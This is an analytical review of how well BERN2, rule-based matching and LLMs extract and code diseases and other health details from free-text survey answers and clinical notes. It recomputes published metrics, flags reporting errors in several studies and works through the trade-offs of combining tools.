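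The researchers scored the output on 100 records, and expected the free text to mention a disease in only half of them. Human annotators made the reference standard by correcting BERN2's output and assigning MeSH codes. Mentions and codes both had to match the reference exactly to count as correct.

| Measure, as published | BERN2 |
|---|---|
| F1 for finding mentions | 87.9% |
| "Accuracy" for finding mentions | 83.1% |
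| True positive rate | 93.2% |
| False positive rate | 35.7% |
| Accuracy for codes | 79.2% |

BERN2 marked a disease in 35.7% of the items that did not contain one, although Beeri and colleagues describe this false positive rate as low. It is also unclear what the 83.1% measures, because the table presents it as the accuracy of finding mentions and the text as the F1 for choosing codes.

The paper gives no counts, but the percentages are precise enough to work backwards from. The counts below are a reconstruction, not published data:

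| Items in the 100 records | Reconstructed count |
|---|---|
| Diseases that BERN2 found | 123 |
| – with the right code | 115 |
| – with the wrong code | 8 |
| Diseases that BERN2 missed | 9 |
| Other items that BERN2 marked as diseases | 25 |
| Other items that BERN2 left alone | 45 |
| Total | 202 |

These counts give a true positive rate of 123/132 = 93.2%, a false positive rate of 25/70 = 35.7% and an F1 of 246/280 = 87.9%. No smaller set of whole numbers fits all three percentages. The 83.1% is the precision for mentions, 123/148, which matches neither of its two labels. The accuracy for mentions would be 83.2%. The accuracy for codes is 160/202 = 79.2%, if the 160 consists of the 115 correctly coded diseases and the 45 items that BERN2 correctly left untagged.

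Two other figures from the reconstruction are more useful to a team that wants disease labels. BERN2 produced 148 codes, of which 115 (78%) were right. It found and correctly coded 115 of the 132 diseases in the records (87%). Most of its wrong codes were for things that were not diseases, and eight were the wrong code for a real disease.

Some of the 25 false positives may be harmless boundary differences, each of which would also count as a miss. There were only nine misses, so boundary differences probably explain at most nine of the false positives, and the other 16 or more would be real mistakes.

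#### Why the score may be too high

These results are surprisingly close to those on research abstracts, which should be easier than survey answers. On abstracts, the F1 for finding diseases was 0.886 and BioSyn alone got 93.5% of codes right, the same share as in the reconstruction here (115 of 123). The spelling had been corrected beforehand, which would have helped, and giving the annotators BERN2's output with its boundaries already drawn probably helped too.

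The choice of records also affects precision. In the reconstruction, 65% of the items are diseases, but answers to most questions about lifestyle and environment will mention few. If BERN2 kept the same true and false positive rates on 1,000 items, 100 of them diseases, it would find 93 of the diseases and wrongly mark about 321 other items, so only 22% of its marked items would be diseases. The real figure could be better, because Beeri and colleagues do not explain how they chose the 70 non-disease items, which may have been unusually confusing. Even so, the 83% precision in the test sample does not carry over to the other 57,685 records.

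The sample is also small. If the 202 items were independent, an accuracy of 79.2% would have a 95% confidence interval from about 73% to 84%. Because several items come from the same record, the true uncertainty is larger.

Finally, the scoring rule ignores assertion status, as BERN2 does, so it would count the code for asthma as correct for "my mum has asthma". The 79% therefore measures only the accuracy of finding and coding disease names, and the accuracy of deciding which participants have a disease is unknown.

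### Did the LLMs improve on BERN2?

Beeri and colleagues state in their abstract that adding LLMs "further improved accuracy", particularly when the prompt contained worked examples and retrieved MeSH entries. They tested Llama and Mistral models, all released by April 2024. In the setup they rated best, an LLM received a mention, the code BERN2 had chosen for it, and the MeSH entry with its description and synonyms. The LLM had to decide whether the mention and the code matched, then write a short summary.

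| Prompt with examples and retrieval | Word overlap with reference summaries | Agreement with BERN2 | Agreement with human labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.80 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.77 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| BERN2 alone | – | – | 0.79 |

Only the last column bears on the claim. Llama 3 8B agreed with the human labels 80% of the time, and BERN2 without any LLM had an accuracy of 79.2%. If both figures refer to the same 202 items, the difference is one or two items. The other two models did worse than BERN2 alone. A variant that let the researchers switch the examples and the retrieval on or off for each query reached only 0.63 with Mixtral.

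The paper's evidence of a "substantial" improvement is the 97% in the first column, which is a ROUGE-1 score. ROUGE-1 counts the words that a generated summary shares with a reference summary, so it doesn't measure accuracy. "The participant reports type 1 diabetes" shares five of its six words with "The participant reports type 2 diabetes", so it would score 0.83 despite naming the wrong disease. The coherence score, 0.90 for Llama 3 8B, compares vectors that represent the meaning of sentences, and it doesn't measure whether the code is right either.

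The researchers also used these summary scores to choose how the software searched MeSH. They compared three ways of converting text to vectors, and the default gave more word overlap (0.66) than one built for biomedical papers (0.57). The comparison doesn't show which of the three found the right MeSH entry most often.

All three LLMs agreed with BERN2 more often than with the humans, which could mean that they tended to accept whatever code the prompt suggested. A model that only approves or rejects BERN2's codes also cannot find the nine diseases that BERN2 missed. Even so, in the reconstruction, a perfect checker would reject all 25 false positives and raise the accuracy from 79% to 92%, but the LLMs fell far short of that.

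#### Reasoning step by step

Beeri and colleagues also tried chain-of-thought prompting, which asks a model to write out intermediate steps before its answer. They conclude that it did not help, possibly because the models were too small. Converting their percentages into counts gives a more complicated result:

| Model and prompt | Correct BERN2 codes accepted | Correct BERN2 codes rejected |
|---|---|---|
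| Llama 3 8B, no reasoning | 109 | 6 |
| Llama 3 8B, "simple" reasoning prompt | 107 | 8 |
| Llama 3 70B, no reasoning | 77 | 38 |
| Llama 3 70B, "strong" reasoning prompt | 99 | 16 |

Reasoning made the small model slightly worse but the large model considerably better.

The two counts add up to 115 in these four rows and in the paper's other four. That is the reconstructed number of diseases for which BERN2 had already chosen the right code, so the researchers seem to have scored the LLMs only on correct codes. On such a test, a program that approved every code would get a perfect score, and an LLM would get no credit for catching BERN2's mistakes. Llama 3 8B may have come first because it was the most likely to approve any code. Its reported "normalised performance" of 1.00 is its score divided by the best score, which was its own.

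#### Simple prompts and "hallucination"

In the first experiments, the LLMs received no worked examples. The "Concept vs Concept" prompt gave 83.3% correct answers with Mixtral and 71.2% with the smaller Mistral 7B. The "Concept vs Mention" prompt gave 76.5% with Mixtral and 58.5% with Mistral 7B.

Mixtral's 83.3% is hard to compare with BERN2's 79.2% because the paper doesn't specify which items the models judged. A checker that approved every code would be right for 78% of all 148 codes that BERN2 produced, and for 93% of the 123 that it attached to real diseases. Mixtral's score is above the first baseline and well below the second.

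The paper also gives "hallucination rates" of 16.7% for Mixtral and 28.8% for Mistral with the first prompt. These are 100 minus the percentage of correct answers, so they include every kind of error and don't show how often the models invented a disease. Beeri and colleagues say the first prompt produced more hallucination than the second, but they give no rate for the second. Calculated the same way, the second prompt's rates would be higher, at 23.5% for Mixtral and 41.5% for Mistral.

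#### Fine-tuning

The largest apparent gain in the paper comes from fine-tuning Mixtral on ORIGINS data. Its published F1 against the human labels rose from 21.0% to 88.9%. But the starting figure is almost certainly a mistake:

| Mixtral against the human labels | Precision | Recall | F1, as published | Accuracy, as published | F1, recalculated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 85.7% | 92.3% | 21.0% | 88.9% | 88.9% |
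| Fine-tuned, 4 classes | 100% | 80.0% | 88.9% | 83.3% | 88.9% |
| Fine-tuned, 10 classes | 100% | 84.2% | 91.4% | 30.7% | 91.4% |

The reported F1 of 21.0% cannot be right, because F1 always lies between precision and recall, which are 85.7% and 92.3%. The correct value is 88.9%, the figure in the accuracy column, so the accuracy and F1 values seem to be swapped in that row. The same swap appears in the comparison with BERN2's labels, where the recalculated F1 before fine-tuning is 88.0%. After correction, F1 against the human labels is the same before fine-tuning and after fine-tuning with four classes, and F1 against BERN2's labels falls from 88% to 80%.

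On the corrected reading, accuracy with ten classes rose from 21% to 31% after fine-tuning. Both figures are consistent with a test set of 62 items, with 13 correct before fine-tuning and 19 after. The 83.3% for four classes doesn't fit 62 items. It requires a total divisible by six, possibly as few as six items, so it isn't comparable with the other two figures.

The F1 and accuracy scores are also inconsistent with each other. By the paper's formulas, a model with an F1 of 91% must have an accuracy of at least 84%, but the table lists 31%. The accuracy must include items that the precision and recall leave out, perhaps those to which the model gave no usable answer. The F1 scores in this part of the paper therefore probably overstate how well the models did.

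Llama 3 8B, the best model at checking codes, got only two of the 62 items right after fine-tuning. With retrieval, the fine-tuned Mixtral reached 32% accuracy and the original Mixtral 31%. Beeri and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning brought only marginal improvements, which is a fairer summary than their table makes it seem.

The researchers posted a revised version of the paper in December 2024, two months after the first, with the same tables and the same claim about accuracy. The pilot supports a narrower conclusion, that BERN2 can find and code many of the diseases people name in cleaned survey text and that LLMs from early 2024 did not measurably improve its output. The researchers always gave the LLMs BERN2's codes along with the answers, so the pilot doesn't show how an LLM would do alone. Current models are also much more capable.

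### Medicines in the Lifelines survey

A Dutch project better shows how well simple matching works on text people type into questionnaires. Lifelines follows more than 160,000 people in the northern Netherlands, and 42,539 of them answered its first COVID-19 questionnaire in spring 2020. Nine questions had a text box for medicines not covered by the tick-boxes, and participants entered 25,276 replies in the first week. Kellmann, Lanting and colleagues (2023), in *Semi-automatic translation of medicine usage data (in Dutch, free-text)*, describe how they converted the replies into ATC codes, the World Health Organization's classification of drugs.

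Without using an LLM, the researchers built a list of Dutch drug names with their codes, removed doses, company names and filler words from the answers, and used software called SORTA to compare the spelling of each term with the names in the list. SORTA accepted exact matches and showed an expert the most similar names for the rest.

| | First question | Second question | Third question | "Any other drugs" |
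|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replies | 4,320 | 827 | 79 | 16,673 |
| Different replies | 1,627 | 435 | 65 | 6,662 |
| Terms after splitting | 1,834 | 640 | 74 | 7,267 |
| Exact match | 45% | 40% | 61% | 35% |
| Match at 83% similarity | 60% | 48% | 69% | 49% |

An expert worked through the first three questions. The software's top suggestions began to go wrong at a similarity of about 83%, so Kellmann and colleagues used that as the threshold for two questions. They chose the threshold using the same answers they then coded, so another survey might need a different one. The broadest of the four questions in the table, about any other drugs, had the lowest share of exact matches and is the most like an open question about health problems.

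With SORTA, the expert coded 5.25 answers a minute, compared with 2.56 by hand. At these speeds, the roughly 11,000 different replies from the first week would take about 35 hours instead of 72. The same expert did both parts of the comparison, on only 100 terms, so the saving is approximate.

Two other measures reduced the work at least as much. Many participants typed the same thing, including the same misspellings, so coding each distinct reply once cut the number of replies to code by a factor of about 2.3. In later questionnaires, Lifelines first asked whether a person's medicines had changed since the last one, and the number of free-text answers fell to about a tenth. Both measures would work equally well for diseases, whichever tool did the coding.

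Automatic cleaning can also change what participants wrote. In this project, the patterns that stripped out doses accidentally shortened two of the 2,548 terms. Kellmann and colleagues warn that spell checkers can do the same. Beeri and colleagues corrected spelling before running BERN2 but did not measure whether this altered any answers.

Attempts to improve the word list can make matching worse. The list had 140 entries for aspirin, so Kellmann and colleagues tried merging names that shared a code. In a small test, SORTA then matched 37 of 60 terms correctly, down from 48.

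Drug names are easier to identify than diseases because each product has an official name and the answer box usually contains only a drug name. People can describe a disease without naming it, so a rule-based tool would probably match fewer disease answers exactly and leave a larger share for an expert.

### Survey answers on other subjects

The most careful comparison of LLMs on open survey answers, *AIn't Nothing But a Survey?*, looked at people's reasons for taking part in surveys. It used 5,072 German answers that two people had sorted into 22 categories, such as interest, payment and helping science, with close agreement (a kappa of 0.91). Respondents wrote each reason on a separate line, so most answers belonged to one category. This made the task easier than coding a health answer that lists several conditions.

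GPT-4o, with prompts but no further training, had a macro F1 of about 0.7. Adding category definitions and one example of each category to the prompt made little difference. The examples did help two smaller models, Llama 3.2 (3 billion parameters) and Mistral NeMo, whose scores rose by 0.18, but neither came close to GPT-4o. After fine-tuning on 4,048 of the answers, GPT-4o reached 0.87 on the other 1,024.

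An older method did better than the prompted models. An earlier study had sorted the same survey's answers with a support vector machine, which learns from labelled examples and needs little computing power. Its median F1 across the categories was 0.83, against 0.72 for the best prompt and 0.88 for the fine-tuned GPT-4o. It learned from 5,000 labelled answers, about as many as the fine-tuning used. For this survey, prompting an LLM saved labelling but was less accurate.

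The German researchers cite a study with the opposite result, in which prompted LLMs did much better than support vector machines and BERT on British survey answers about the country's most important issue. They suggest that the British question was easier because it covers a familiar subject in English. Common diseases are also a familiar subject, so an LLM may need less help with "asthma" than with a German's reasons for filling in questionnaires. Nobody has tested this on the same scale with health answers.

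#### Answers with no content

GPT-4o's main weakness was classifying uninformative answers. The human coders put replies such as "don't know", "xxx" and "???" into a "no reason" category, but GPT-4o left more than 60% of them uncategorised, apparently treating them as if there were no answer to classify. Fine-tuning corrected most of these errors, which accounts for much of its overall gain.

Replies such as "No" to a question about further health problems are common in health questionnaires, as the Millennium Cohort Study found. Such a reply is a real answer, and a study that records it as missing loses a participant who does not have the disease. A short list of rules could handle most of these replies before the text goes to an LLM.

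The errors also changed how common each category appeared to be. For example, the prompted models assigned too few answers to the catch-all categories, whereas the fine-tuned model's category shares matched the human ones. The test set was a random part of the same dataset, with the same mix of categories as the training set, so that match might not hold for a new question.

Consistency between runs was a poor guide to accuracy. The researchers ran every prompt twice at temperature zero. Mistral NeMo gave identical answers both times but was much less accurate than GPT-4o, which changed a few of its answers.

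### How much does agreement prove?

Several newer studies report how well LLM coding agrees with human coding, or with other LLMs, and the figures need careful reading.

Bergmann, Gheorghiu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs for Survey Text Analysis*, compared GPT-5.4 with human coders on 903 answers from a European survey of PhD students. Without a list of categories, each side invented short codes from the answers, then grouped the codes into themes. Because the two sides used different names, the researchers compared the groupings with the adjusted Rand index, which checks whether the two sides agree on putting each pair of answers together or apart. Random grouping scores 0 and identical grouping scores 1.

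The index averaged 0.61 for codes and 0.54 for themes, but it varied a lot between questions. For codes, it was 0.85 for answers to "anything else" and 0.35 for suggestions about improving students' finances. Bergmann and colleagues describe the averages as close to the consistency within the human coders, which was 0.68. That figure compares each person's codes with the same person's themes, and only one person coded each question. It therefore doesn't measure how often two people agree, and it can't show that GPT-5.4 agrees with a person as closely as another person would.

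This open-ended sorting also differs from phenotyping, which starts with a fixed vocabulary. The Rand index measures only how answers are grouped, so a coder that put all the asthma answers under the code for bronchitis could get a perfect score while assigning those participants the wrong disease.

*Development and Nationwide Multicentre Evaluation of Guideline-Grounded Large Language Model Chatbots*, a study of chatbots for people with rheumatic diseases, reports much higher agreement. An LLM sorted users' written comments about the chatbots by topic and agreed with human coding 97.3% of the time on average. The five most common topics each appeared in 11% to 29% of comments, so if the researchers counted agreement topic by topic, a coder that never assigned any of the five would still have agreed with the humans about 82% of the time. The LLM did far better than that, but sorting comments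 into a few broad topics is much simpler than choosing among thousands of disease codes.

Using several LLMs does not remove the need for human labels. In *Structured AI Demonstrations and Student LLM Use in Engineering Mechanics* (2026), three LLMs independently coded 756 answers from engineering students. They gave identical codes for 445 answers (59%), and the researchers accepted those codes directly. The paper notes that this agreement shows the coding is reliable, but not that it is valid against human judgement. Models trained on similar text can make the same mistake. For example, if all three read "type 2" as the participant's own diabetes when the answer refers to the participant's mother, the wrong label would be accepted because the models agree.

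### Health questions in people's own words

Health forum posts are longer than survey answers, but both are written by people describing their health in everyday language. *Assessing Large Language Models in Building a Structured Dataset* (2025) used 2,800 posts from r/AskDocs, a Reddit forum where people ask doctors questions. Medical students recorded 15 facts about each post, including the person's age and sex, whether the condition was chronic, and whether the writer was asking for someone else. The best LLMs, Llama 3 70B and GPT-4 with a few worked examples, each averaged 87.4% accuracy.

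That average combines easy items with hard ones. The students agreed well about age and sex but much less about the medical content. One student classified a post asking whether poison ivy was contagious as a question about a diagnosis, while two others chose symptoms. In another post, about a seven-year-old's urinary infection, the students disagreed about the writer's relationship to the patient. Seven in ten posts had only two student readers, so the lead researcher settled every disagreement about them. When people disagree this much, an LLM's score depends partly on whose classification was used as the reference.

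The researchers chose LLMs because they considered hand-written patterns impractical for such varied text. For example, a pattern looking for a person's race could easily misread a Japanese man's post about "a white lump". They did not test any patterns, so the study doesn't show how much worse rules would have done. They also didn't ask the models for disease codes.

Many research teams still code survey diagnoses by hand. In *Emergency department visits due to severe falls*, a German study, participants often named their illnesses in lay language, and the study team later assigned the ICD-10 codes. Others have moved to LLMs without measuring the errors. *A multinational cross-sectional survey on the use of AI-based voice assistance systems* used GPT-5 to translate and analyse open answers from emergency medical staff, and reports that the prompts were not formally validated beforehand.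 Mistakes there might misrepresent some opinions about a product, but a team that coded diseases this way would not know how many of its cases were real.

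## Does combining the methods make extraction more reliable?

Combining tools helps when they make different mistakes. A second tool can remove false positives from the first one's list, and merging two lists can recover missed diseases, but reducing one kind of error usually increases the other. In studies that merged or chained separate tools, F1 was usually no more than 0.03 higher than for the best single tool.

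### Ways of combining tools

If a tagger lists all three conditions in the earlier questionnaire answer, "had asthma as a kid, mum has type 2, no heart probs", an LLM that checks the list against the answer can remove the mother's diabetes and the denied heart problems. Beeri and colleagues tried a similar design on the ORIGINS survey, but their LLMs checked codes, not assertion status. *A Unified Biomedical Named Entity Recognition Framework with Large Language Models* (2025) reverses the roles, with an LLM proposing entities and a trained classifier rejecting those with the wrong boundaries or type.

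Other designs run both tools on the text and merge their lists, or use rules to find the mentions and a neural model to classify their status. Retrieval gives an LLM vocabulary entries or worked examples that resemble the text. Finally, rules can select which records or sentences to send to an LLM, which is more expensive to run.

| Design | Effect on missed diseases | Effect on false positives |
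|---|---|---|
| One tool proposes, another checks | Cannot recover any, may add some | Fewer |
| Merge, keeping what either tool finds | Fewer | More |
| Merge, keeping only what both find | More | Fewer |
| Rules find, neural model judges status | Cannot recover any, may add some | Fewer |
| LLM with retrieval | Varies | Varies |
| Rules select text, LLM reads it | Cannot recover any in skipped text | Fewer, if the skipped text would have misled the LLM |

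### What checking and merging do to the scores

Suppose that 100 survey records contain 132 diseases. A tagger finds 123 of them, misses nine and wrongly marks 25 other items. These counts match the reconstruction of BERN2's results on ORIGINS, but the other figures here are invented. An LLM that checks the tagger's list removes 20 of the false positives but also six real diseases. A different LLM reads the records without seeing the tagger's list. It finds 116 diseases, including six that the tagger missed, and wrongly marks 20 other items, five of which the tagger also marked.

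| | True positives | False positives | Misses | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tagger alone | 123 | 25 | 9 | 83% | 93% | 0.88 |
| Tagger, then LLM check | 117 | 5 | 15 | 96% | 89% | 0.92 |
| Separate LLM alone | 116 | 20 | 16 | 85% | 88% | 0.87 |
| Either tool | 129 | 40 | 3 | 76% | 98% | 0.86 |
| Both tools | 110 | 5 | 22 | 96% | 83% | 0.89 |

The check gives the best F1, but it misses more diseases than the tagger does. Keeping what either tool finds leaves only three misses but produces 40 false positives.

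Removing items from a tool's output raises F1 only if the share of them that were right is below half the old F1, and adding items raises it only if that share is above half. This follows from F1 = 2TP / (E + T), where TP is the number of correct items extracted, E the number of items extracted and T the number of true items. Removing k items, r of which were right, changes F1 to 2(TP − r) / (E + T − k), which is higher only if r / k is below TP / (E + T). The tagger's F1 is 0.88, so the threshold is 44%. The checker removed 26 items, of which six (23%) were right, so F1 rose. Merging added 21 items, of which six (29%) were right, so F1 fell.

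F1 is a poor guide for a team that needs a list of cases with few false positives. At an F1 of 0.88, merging the methods' labels raises the score even if 55% of the added labels are wrong.

Merging is riskier still for rare diseases. Imagine 10,000 participants, 100 of whom have a disease, and two tools that each have a recall of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.99. If their errors are independent, the results are:

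| Who counts as a case | Real cases found | False cases | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone one tool marks | 80 | 99 | 45% |
| Anyone either tool marks | 96 | 197 | 33% |
| Anyone both tools mark | 64 | 1 | 98% |

### When both tools make the same mistake

The 98% in the last row depends on the two tools' errors being independent, which they rarely are, because the same wording can mislead both. If the tools shared half of their false cases, requiring both to agree would leave about 50 false cases and a precision of 56%.

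When two tools make the same errors, using one to check the other can give worse results than not checking. If the LLM in the survey example accepted 20 of the tagger's 25 false positives and still rejected six real diseases, F1 would fall from 0.88 to 0.87. Showing an LLM the tagger's answer may make it more likely to accept the tagger's errors, as may have happened on ORIGINS. Shared errors also make merging the outputs less useful, because two tools that miss the same diseases don't improve each other's recall but still add their separate false positives.

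Having a different model check the extracted labels may help. *Whole body CT attenuation and volume charts from routine clinical scans* describes a pipeline that reads radiology reports to find abnormal organs. Compared with a Llama model alone, adding a second stage in which Google's MedGemma cross-checked the labels clearly raised precision and kept recall at 0.92. The cross-checked labels also matched the reference better than a majority vote of the first-stage models did.

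Agreement between models still needs interpreting with care. *Beyond Agreement* (2026) treats agreement among several LLMs as a sign that a term is salient, and trains a separate scorer to decide which candidates a curator should review. It also notes that adding a tool such as BERN2 produces more candidates, but they still need to be verified.

### Merging rules with an LLM

The clearest test of merging methods concerns social determinants of health, such as housing, employment and food security. In *Extracting Social Determinants of Health From Electronic Health Records*, Wang, Kabir and colleagues (2026) labelled 226 short passages from the notes of 171 patients in the Mass General Brigham hospitals, using seven domains and 23 narrower subcategories. Their rules had a precision of 0.96 for domains but a recall of only 0.68, which makes them a good candidate for merging.

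The researchers merged the rules with the majority answer from three prompts for OpenAI's o4-mini. One prompt required explicit evidence, another accepted strongly implied evidence, and the third also accepted what was reasonably likely.

| Domain labels | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 alone, five examples | 0.96 | 0.84 | 0.89 |
| Rules or o4-mini, strict prompt only | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
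| Rules or o4-mini committee | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Rules and o4-mini committee | 0.99 | 0.60 | 0.74 |

Accepting a label from either source raised recall, while requiring both nearly eliminated false positives but lost 40% of the true labels. The two sources caught different labels. The rules recognised "involved in church community" as a social resource, which the GPT models missed. The GPT models identified "needs WIC" (a US food programme) as a sign that a patient was short of food. Of the 402 labels that the best combination produced, 32 came from the rules alone and 140 from the committee alone.

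The gain is less certain than the scores suggest. The confidence intervals for GPT-5 alone (0.86 to 0.92) and the best combination (0.89 to 0.94) overlap. The researchers also chose the passages using the rules' search patterns, so the test contained no passages that the patterns would have skipped. They acknowledge that this may inflate the rules' contribution. They also tested a GPT model on 500 passages chosen without the patterns, but only 42 mentioned a social determinant.

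Most of the gain came from adding the rules, which cost almost nothing to run. Using a committee of three prompts raised F1 by another 0.01 but tripled the number of requests. At the study's price of 0.8 cents per passage for each prompt, processing 100,000 passages would cost about $2,400 with three prompts, compared with $800 for one.

For the narrower subcategories, such as job loss, the rules had a precision of only 0.64 on the development data, so the researchers left them out of the merger. The committee didn't help on these subcategories either, as its majority vote scored 0.87 and the strict prompt alone scored 0.88.

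### Checking an LLM's output with patterns

Rules can also check an LLM's output by confirming that each answer appears in the text. Morgado, Valdeira and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Reliably Extract Physiology Index Values from Coronary Angiography Reports?*, tested this on 1,342 Portuguese reports of X-ray examinations of the heart's arteries. LLMs extracted two kinds of pressure measurement, FFR and iFR, for each artery, and a pattern-matching rule then discarded any number that did not occur in the report.

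| GPT-OSS 20B, no examples | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free output | 0.871 | 0.884 | 0.877 |
| Free output, then pattern check | 0.870 | 0.879 | 0.874 |
| Constrained decoding | 0.657 | 0.803 | 0.723 |
| Constrained decoding, then pattern check | 0.858 | 0.739 | 0.794 |

With free output, the pattern check lowered F1 slightly. Doctors had typed values such as ",93" and "089", which the LLM correctly changed to 0.93 and 0.89, but the check rejected them because the corrected numbers were not in the report. Survey answers contain many misspellings, so an exact check of disease names would also reject correct extractions. Asking the LLM to quote the original words, and checking the quotation, would avoid this.

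OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS model produced many more false values with constrained decoding than with free output. The check removed enough of them to raise F1 by 0.07, but F1 was still lower than for free output without a check. A check is therefore most useful when the first tool makes many errors that the check can detect.

#### The wording of the prompt

In the same study, a small change to the JSON template in the prompt mattered far more than the pattern check. One version of the template, which the LLMs had to fill in, listed all ten fields in a row, and the other grouped them by artery.

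| F1 | Fields in a row | Fields grouped by artery |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, no examples | 0.874 | 0.714 |
| Mistral 7B, implausible examples | 0.871 | 0.311 |
| Llama 3 8B, no examples | 0.878 | 0.817 |
| MedGemma 4B, no examples | 0.880 | 0.692 |
| GPT-OSS 20B, no examples | 0.877 | 0.881 |

The "implausible" examples contained measurements outside the possible range, so the researchers could recognise and delete any that a model copied. All four models looked equally good with the first template, but testing the second showed that only GPT-OSS, the largest, was insensitive to the layout. A team that has tuned a combination of tools around one prompt cannot assume that its scores will hold after a minor edit to the prompt.

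### Rules that find, neural models that judge

Rules find names well but handle context poorly, so Schmidt and colleagues added a neural negation detector to their rules for Crohn's disease. *Extracting Post-Acute Sequelae of SARS-CoV-2 Infection Symptoms from Clinical Notes* (Bai, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar pipeline for long COVID, built as part of RECOVER, a US research programme. It finds symptoms with a dictionary of 798 medical concepts, then uses a BERT model to decide whether the patient currently has each one. The pipeline had an F1 of 0.82 on notes from one New York centre and 0.76 on 100 notes from ten other health systems. The detailed results list a slightly lower F1, 0.745, for the BERT model the researchers chose.

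These scores measure only the second step, because the annotators judged mentions that the dictionary had already found. A symptom missing from the dictionary could not count as an error. Bai and colleagues estimated the dictionary's recall by running GPT-4 on 20 of the notes. The dictionary found 640 correct mentions and GPT-4 found 180. Together they found 706 distinct correct mentions, so the dictionary's estimated recall was 640 / 706, or 91%.

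That figure is an upper limit, because the 706 leaves out every mention that both tools missed. The two lists share 640 + 180 − 706 = 114 mentions, so the dictionary found only 63% of the 180 that GPT-4 found. If GPT-4's mentions were a random sample of all those in the notes, 63% would be the better estimate of the dictionary's recall. They probably are not, so the true recall is uncertain.

When one method passes its results to another, their recalls multiply. At the New York centre, the BERT model recognised about 75% of the present symptoms that the dictionary passed to it. The chain therefore finds at most 68% of the present symptoms (0.91 × 0.75) if the dictionary's recall is 91%, and about 47% if it is 63%.

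Two other combinations might work better, but the researchers did not test them. The first is merging the lists, which would have added 66 correct mentions and at most nine wrong ones, a clear gain by the half-F1 rule. The second is using GPT-4 instead of BERT to judge whether the symptoms the dictionary found were present. GPT-4 might do better because it had a weighted F1 of 0.98 on its own 180 mentions, but BERT's score comes from different mentions, and one researcher graded GPT-4's answers after seeing them.

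*Design and implementation of a natural language processing system at the point of care* describes MiADE, software that links a tagger, models for context and a series of filters to suggest entries for patients' problem lists. For diagnoses, the full chain had a precision of 0.65, a recall of 0.75 and an F1 of 0.70.

#### Letting the neural model overrule the rules

A neural model can also correct the rules' misses if it is run on every sentence. *Identifying Asthma-Related Symptoms From Electronic Health Records* (Xie, Zeiger and colleagues, 2025) used rules and BERT to find cough, breathlessness, wheezing and chest tightness in notes from Kaiser Permanente, a Californian health system. The rules' "yes" was changed to "no" when BERT gave the symptom a low enough probability, and their "no" was changed to "yes" when the probability was high enough.

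| F1 per sentence | Rules | BERT | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cough | 0.953 | 0.953 | 0.966 |
| Breathlessness | 0.951 | 0.910 | 0.954 |
| Wheezing | 0.956 | 0.935 | 0.957 |
| Chest tightness | 0.956 | 0.946 | 0.961 |

The gains are small, and the test could hardly have shown a loss. The researchers chose the cut-offs that gave the highest F1 on the same 1,600 notes they used for the final scores. With some of the possible cut-offs, BERT never overrules the rules, so the combination would at least match the rules alone. A fair test would need notes that were not used to choose the cut-offs. The study is better evidence that rules carefully developed through repeated revision on 8,000 labelled notes can work well alone for four symptoms.

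### Retrieval with a fixed list

Retrieved examples can help an LLM that must choose from a fixed list of labels. Karim and Uzuner (2026), in *MasonNLP at MEDIQA-SYNUR 2026*, tested this on synthetic transcripts of nurses' observations. The LLM had to choose from 193 items, such as mobility or oxygen saturation, and give each chosen item a permitted value. For every new transcript, software retrieved the most similar of 122 labelled transcripts and added them to the prompt. The researchers also tried replacing the full list with a shortlist of items likely to be relevant.

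| F1 | Llama 4 Scout | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Full list | 0.613 | 0.773 |
| Shortlist | 0.689 | 0.761 |
| Full list and retrieved examples | 0.725 | 0.803 |
| Shortlist and retrieved examples | 0.732 | 0.774 |

Retrieved examples helped both models, mostly by reducing misses. With the full list, they raised GPT-5.2's recall from 0.73 to 0.82 but lowered its precision from 0.82 to 0.79. The shortlist helped the smaller model but not GPT-5.2. Without examples, the shortlist raised GPT-5.2's recall to 0.84 but lowered its precision to 0.70. Karim and Uzuner suggest that a shortlist works like a checklist and leads the model to report items on weak evidence. A shortlist of diseases that a participant might have could have the same effect.

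The researchers then had GPT-5.2 check its own best answers against the transcript, which raised F1 by less than 0.001. One would expect such a small gain when the checker has the same weaknesses as the tool it checks.

Some of the remaining errors came from a difference in format. The reference answers wrote certain identifiers with a leading zero ("03") and the system omitted it ("3"), which accounted for 147 of the 485 misses and 159 of the 608 false positives. If all 147 answers were otherwise right, fixing the format would raise F1 from 0.80 to about 0.86, a larger gain than retrieval and the audit achieved together. The system also wrongly reported a "secondary diagnosis" 61 times, though the reference answers contained only three.

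### Choosing what the LLM reads

Running an LLM on all the text is slow, so some teams first use a faster method to select what it reads. *PrecLLM* describes a system that searches notes for keywords and passes each matching sentence, with the sentences before and after it, to a small LLM on a local computer. When a complete keyword list is hard to write, the system can search for sentences with a similar meaning instead.

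In *Who labels best?*, Fink, Bischoff and colleagues (2026) combined rules with an LLM to extract information from 2,923 German CT reports about pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. Doctors had written the reports from a template with 14 fields. The rules accepted a field if its text exactly matched a permitted value, and the LLM read the other fields.

| | Typical F1 | Hours for all reports |
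|---|---|---|
| Rules alone | 0.81 | About 0 |
| LLM alone (median of 22 models) | 0.95 | 6.7 |
| Rules, then LLM for failures | 0.99 | 1.0 |
| Radiologists | 0.92 | 32.2 |

Sending only the rules' failures to an LLM cut the number of requests by 86%. But the best LLMs alone reached 0.98, so the main benefit of the combination over them was speed. The reference standard favoured the rules, because the researchers assumed that every field the rules accepted was correct and had radiologists review only the rest. An audit of 400 accepted fields found no errors, so a large bias is unlikely.

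This design works because the system can detect when the rules fail. Unexpected text in a template field is an obvious failure, but if the rules find no disease in an open survey answer, it could mean either that the participant is healthy or that the rules missed something. Even in this study, the researchers did not send fields marked as missing to the LLM, and they left those fields out of the scores.

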